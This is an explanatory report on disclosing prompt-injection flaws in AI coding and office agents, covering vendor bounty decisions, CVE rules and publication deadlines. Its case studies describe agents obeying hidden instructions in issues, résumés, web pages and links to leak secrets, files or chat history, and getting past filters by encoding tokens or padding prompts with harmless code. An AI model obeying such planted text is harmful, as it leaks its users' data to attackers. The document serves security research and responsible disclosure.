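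The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* lists Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* both give the figure. All three companies confirmed the findings.

Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but blocked the command he had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that an attacker could read the same secrets with another command, though he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. Google added protective instructions to the agent's prompt without reducing what the agent could do.

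GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with code from Copilot showing that GitHub had tried to keep these secrets away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It described the leak as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

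None of the companies assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory, according to The Next Web, which attributes this partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. The CVE rules did explicitly cover AI products throughout this period, but CNAs lacked detailed guidance on prompt injection and did not have to follow the rules' recommendations.

### Users who stayed on old versions

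The missing IDs matter most to developers who pin a tool, which means setting their project to use one exact version so that an update can't break anything. A pinned copy of Anthropic's reviewer wouldn't receive the new block on the dangerous command, so its users would have to learn about the flaw and change the version themselves.

Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, was in force at the time. It contains the same recommendation to assign an ID when others need to act, and the same rules on AI technology, missing fixes and doubtful cases. Guan published his account on April 15, 2026, so the flaws were also public. On a plain reading of the rules, the flaws in Anthropic's and Google's tools should have received IDs.

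The vendors have some arguments on their side. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a project. An outsider could attack Claude's reviewer through a fork only if the project's maintainers had relaxed this protection. Version 4.1.0 recommended against treating a well-documented change to a default setting as a vulnerability. This is a better defense for Anthropic than saying it never designed the tool to resist injection, since users could reasonably expect a security reviewer not to publish their keys. It doesn't help Google much, because the attack on Gemini came through issues, not pull requests.

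GitHub's case is different because GitHub operates the Copilot agent, so users can't stay on an old version. But they still had risks to assess. Guan advised them to check issues they had already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, and anyone who found an attack would need to replace the exposed credentials. The "architectural limitation" may explain why GitHub had no complete fix, but a flaw doesn't need a complete fix to get a CVE identifier.

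GitHub could also have relied on the bypass rule, since Guan got past three defenses. In version 4.1.0 the rule covered only "detection bypass attacks". That describes how Guan defeated GitHub's scanner for leaked tokens, by encoding them, but not how he got past the filter that was supposed to keep secrets away from the agent's commands. The filter protected one process, but the commands could read the secrets that other processes still held. The 2026 wording extends the rule to mitigation techniques, so it might cover the filter, but then the exception for a faulty implementation would apply.

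Google later warned users of older versions of the same tool about a different flaw. This one, in Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action, let an attacker run code through a malicious settings file. It received a CVE identifier in June 2026, listed in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. In its advisory, reproduced by the security company Corgea, Google explains that the action normally runs the latest version of Gemini CLI and urges anyone who has specified an older one to upgrade. Users of old versions needed much the same notice about Guan's finding.

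After Guan published, a request for CVE IDs could have gone to a Root if the responsible CNAs refused it or didn't answer. Neither his account nor the press reports mention such a request.

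## What a researcher can do after a rejection

When a vendor rejects a report, publishing the flaw may be the only way to warn users. Researchers normally give the vendor some time to fix a flaw before they publish it. The main disclosure rules differ most on whether a vendor should still get that time after it has refused to act.

### Deadlines after a refusal

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. It publishes the details 30 days after the fix, or at the deadline if there is no fix by then. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline may get an extension, and the details then come out by day 120 at the latest. A vendor that declines to fix the flaw loses this protection, and Project Zero opens its report to the public with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of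 the vendor's response. The team reasons that the report now concerns an ordinary bug, which people are normally free to discuss. It says that vendors check its reports more carefully as a result and that serious disagreements are rare.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as an intermediary between researchers and vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises researchers who deal with a vendor themselves that their "implied obligation" to coordinate effectively ends once the vendor has reviewed the report and declined to act. They can then publish or ask a coordinator for help.

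HackerOne gives vendors much more control over publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised on July 27, 2026, each program chooses one of three settings. With the default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, but a report closed as informative or not applicable can be published only if the vendor agrees. The "mutual agreement" setting requires the vendor's agreement for every report. If the program has disabled disclosure, the researcher may not publish at all.

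HackerOne lets a researcher publish as a last resort if a formal disclosure request gets no answer for 180 days, provided the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days and the program's policy doesn't forbid publication. The more permissive 2019 version of the rules, *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, allowed publication after 180 days if the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline. Under the current version, a vendor can block publication indefinitely by refusing the request.

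The 180-day rule is an uncertain last resort because HackerOne's other pages leave it out. The *Code of Conduct* requires the vendor's explicit approval to publish, whatever the report's closing status, and the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that disagreeing with a rating is not a valid reason to publish. A researcher who wants to rely on the rule should first get HackerOne's support staff to confirm in writing that it applies.

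A waiting period gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Once the vendor has refused to fix it, waiting longer only leaves users exposed. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, which Project Zero believes happens regularly.

The researcher still has reasons to delay publication briefly. The refusal may be a mistake that the vendor will correct, and makers of other products with the same flaw may be willing to fix theirs. The researcher may also need time to work out which settings protect users. These tasks take days or weeks, though, and don't justify waiting for a fix that nobody has promised.

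### What breaking a program's rules can cost

Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or any third party until it confirms in writing that they may. It supports their right to publish and describes the request as a matter of timing, but its policy sets no deadline for the confirmation and has no separate rule for rejected reports. A researcher could argue, as Project Zero would, that something Anthropic has rejected is no longer a "discovered vulnerability". That is a fair reading of the policy's wording, but Anthropic also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's guidelines, which explicitly cover rejected reports.

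CERT/CC's advice doesn't resolve this conflict, because it concerns an implied obligation, and a researcher who submits through a platform has agreed to written terms. CERT/CC calls a period of secrecy a courtesy to the vendor only where no binding agreement says otherwise.

Researchers who break those terms can lose rewards or be banned. HackerOne can withhold the reward, and it gives a final warning for a first uncoordinated disclosure and a permanent ban for a second. Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* assign four penalty points that never expire for unauthorized disclosure, enough for a temporary suspension. Contacting a vendor outside the platform adds another point, and five points lead to a ban. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* also allow it to cancel a researcher's rewards in current and future programs. These penalties are a serious threat to people who live on bounties,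 but they probably matter less to a security company that publishes research to attract customers.

The researcher may also lose safe harbor, the vendor's promise not to take legal action. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* treat research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Anthropic's promise covers people who, in its sole judgment, make a good-faith effort to research and disclose flaws under its policy. Publishing without confirmation could therefore put the promise at risk, even if the testing was careful. Losing safe harbor doesn't make the research illegal.

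binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by an independent researcher who works on five bounty platforms, argues that these terms let a vendor bury a serious flaw by calling it informative. The proposed remedy is to return the right to publish after 180 days, whatever the report's status. This seems reasonable for rejected reports, since a vendor that truly considers a report harmless has little to lose from its publication. Vendors do have a legitimate interest in keeping customer data and private correspondence out of a write-up, but the researcher can remove those.

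Under the policy that Bugcrowd recommends for new public programs, vendors commit to allowing publication after they have fixed the flaw. If a vendor rejects a report and never fixes the flaw, that commitment never takes effect. Bugcrowd advises researchers who want to keep their disclosure rights for out-of-scope flaws to report them directly to the vendor. They may have to give up payment, because some vendors, including Atlassian, don't pay for reports sent by email. Before anyone has read the report, the researcher may therefore have to choose between a possible bounty and the freedom to publish.

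### Rejections that vendors reversed

In three recent cases, vendors reversed their position after researchers published reports the vendors had rejected. The fourth case in the table, a leak in Atlassian's assistant Rovo, shows what can happen when a vendor accepts a report.

| Case | Reported | First decision | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI log viewer | November 17, 2025 | Not applicable, December 4 | By January 22, 2026 | OpenAI reopened the report on January 22 and said a fix was underway |
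| Notion AI | December 24, 2025 | Not applicable, December 29 | January 7, 2026 | Notion released a fix that night |
| Claude file upload | October 25, 2025 | Out of scope, one hour later | By October 30, 2025 | Anthropic acknowledged on October 30 that it was in scope |
| Atlassian Rovo | November 4, 2025 | Accepted and paid $6,000, January 6, 2026 | July 2026 | Atlassian released a fix on July 8, 2026 |

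The security company PromptArmor reported the first two. Its *OpenAI API Logs* describes a leak that could get past an application's own defenses. PromptArmor built a mock tool for checking bank customers. Planted text made the model write an image address containing a customer's passport and financial details. The tool blocked the image, but when a developer opened OpenAI's log to find out what had gone wrong, the log page loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker. Bugcrowd's staff closed the report after four rounds of follow-up, and OpenAI later said it had never seen the report.

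In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a résumé contained the attack text in tiny white letters on a white background. By the time Notion's assistant asked the user to approve adding an image to their hiring tracker, the edit had taken effect and the browser had sent the tracker's contents to the attacker. HackerOne's triage closed the report before Notion's team knew of it.

Rehberger's attack on Claude used a file upload instead of an image. By default, the isolated environment where Claude runs code could contact only a short list of servers, including Anthropic's own. Hidden instructions told Claude to save the user's last conversation in a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's access key, which put the file in the attacker's account. Embrace The Red reports that Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue and later blamed that decision on a problem in its process.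 Anthropic changed its position after Rehberger had published, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

All three rejections were triage errors rather than considered decisions by the vendor that the leak was acceptable, but outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The security researcher Michael Bargury shared Embrace The Red's article on October 30 and wrote that Anthropic "won't fix it", the same day Anthropic called the closure a mistake. Microsoft's answer to Russell looks more like a considered refusal, because its reasons matched its published criteria. Anthropic's refusal to treat the effects of automatic file edits as a flaw in Claude Code is also deliberate, since it is written into the policy. A researcher can get a triage error corrected with more evidence, but to overturn a considered refusal they have to change the vendor's mind about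 who is responsible for the risk.

Publication clearly got Notion's attention, since its team contacted PromptArmor the same day, but it may not have been necessary. PromptArmor's timeline lists no appeal between the closure on December 29 and the article nine days later, so a message to the right person might have worked as well. Following HackerOne's current last-resort rule would have taken much longer. If PromptArmor had requested disclosure on the day of the closure and Notion had ignored the request, PromptArmor could not have published before June 27, 2026.

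Anthropic's acknowledgment didn't lead to a quick fix for users. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same upload route in Cowork, Anthropic's new tool for office work. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that the original flaw was still unfixed and that Anthropic was updating Cowork to restrict file access.

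Even after a company accepts a report, the fix can take a long time. loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* describes a link that put the attacker's prompt into a victim's chat with Rovo. One click made Rovo find a secret in the company's documents and send it out in an image address. Atlassian fixed this 246 days after the report. Project Zero's deadline would have expired on February 2, more than five months before the fix. According to Atlassian's *Report A Vulnerability*, the company accepts disclosure requests in its bounty program only after a fix, so loacker had to wait or break the rules.

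These cases can't show how often triage goes wrong, because researchers are most likely to publicize rejections they believe were mistaken, and those who obey a platform's confidentiality rules don't appear in the public record. It would help if platforms published the number of valid findings closed as informative, as binreaper wants.

### Bargury's case for open sharing

Bargury thinks private reporting is often the wrong model for prompt injection. In mbgsec's April 2025 post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that a vendor can block a particular prompt but another will work, often on the same day, so calling the block a fix gives users false confidence. He compares injections to malware. Defenders publish a new virus's hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) as soon as possible, rather than privately reporting the virus to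 Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability. Bargury wants successful injections to be public too, so that users can see how much risk a vendor has accepted on their behalf.

Rehberger's experience with Claude supports the first part of this argument. Claude started refusing his hidden instructions but followed them again when he mixed in harmless lines of code, so blocking his exact text would have achieved very little.

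The comparison with malware is less convincing. Defenders often find a virus because criminals are already using it, whereas a researcher's injection may be new to attackers, who only need to copy the text. Sharing a hash would identify the prompt without revealing it, but changing one word of the prompt changes the hash, so a shared list would stop almost no injections.

Bargury accepts private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture that the vendor can fix. A channel for leaking data is such a mistake if the vendor can close it. Notion's overnight fix changed how the product handled the AI's edits and didn't depend on recognizing the text in the résumé. When such a fix is available, a week or two of private notice could protect users with little downside. Open sharing makes more sense for another wording that gets past a filter, because there may be nothing specific to repair.

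Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers in the short term, because turning one of its reports into a real attack takes a lot of extra work. This is less reassuring for prompt injection, because a working injection can be almost the entire attack, while Project Zero usually publishes one part of a longer chain of exploits. Project Zero also observes that attackers who use published bugs prefer ones that need little further development.

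Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a flaw that had not been fixed when the company, which sells security for AI agents, made it public. A web page contained encrypted instructions and the key, so filters that only read text couldn't recognize the instructions. When a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarize the page, Grok ran code to decrypt the instructions, treated the result as trusted input and leaked the user's chat history.

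Adversa reported this to xAI in June 2026, could still reproduce it on August 19 and published the next day. That was 51 to 80 days after the report, past CERT/CC's usual deadline but within Project Zero's. Adversa doesn't say that xAI rejected the report. It withheld the working attack text but named the encryption methods, so a skilled attacker could probably rebuild it. Defenders also learned from the publication that an agent should restrict actions based on fetched or decrypted content. Bargury is right that blocking Adversa's particular text would not help much, but xAI could still restrict the route the chat history leaves by.

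### From correction to publication

If triage closes even the rewritten report on the coding assistant, the researcher should first find out what the analyst missed. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* recommends describing both the expected and the actual behavior. Here, private code should stay in its repository, but the browser sends it to a stranger's server. She should reply to the stated reason for the closure. If the analyst saw only "prompt injection", she should point to the channel through which the code leaks, as Thacker recommends.

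The researcher's next step is to appeal. If a comment on the report gets no answer within five business days, HackerOne lets her request mediation. She should ask whether the vendor's own security staff have read the report and accept the leak, because the answer would show whether the rejection was a triage error or a considered decision. If she reported outside a platform, she can reasonably email those staff directly. On HackerOne, doing so leads to a warning unless the program has approved another means of contact.

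If the appeal fails, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. It forwards reports to the vendor, publishes the vendor's side if the vendor disagrees, and can assign a CVE ID when the vendor's CNA declines, but it doesn't accept every case. CERT/CC's guidance is that reporters own their information and can publish at any time, but this doesn't release the researcher from an earlier agreement with a platform. Anthropic's ban on telling third parties and Bugcrowd's confidentiality terms both seem to cover coordinators, so a researcher who expects a dispute may do better to approach a coordinator before submitting to a bounty program.

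*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting system that can send one structured report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. It has six required fields, whereas the paper's comparison of 12 existing ways to report AI flaws found forms with seven to 53 fields. For the coding-assistant leak, CERT/CC could receive the report at the same time as the vendor, so the vendor's triage staff would not be the only people to have read it if they closed it by mistake. Makers of similar assistants could also check their own products. FLARE-AI would not oblige a vendor to fix anything, and sending copies to others could still break a bounty program's rules.

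The researcher should notify the vendor before publishing. CERT/CC suggests sending an unresponsive vendor a copy a few days in advance, and doing the same makes sense after a refusal. The message should give the publication date, include the draft and invite a correction or a statement. It must not mention money, because HackerOne treats using disclosure to press for payment as a serious violation. Bugcrowd assigns three points for any threat to disclose, so even a polite notice could be risky there. A formal disclosure request is safer on either platform.

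If she then publishes, she can limit the detail. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which Project Zero publishes only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting. Users of the coding assistant need more than that to protect themselves, so she should tell them that private code can leak through images, which settings reduce the risk, and how the vendor responded. She can leave out the working prompt, as Rehberger and Adversa did. Leaving it out gives less protection when the channel is as well known as image loading, because an attacker who learns that the product loads outside images can write a new prompt. It helps more with an unusual channel like Claude's file upload, although even there a description of the route gives attackers a good start.
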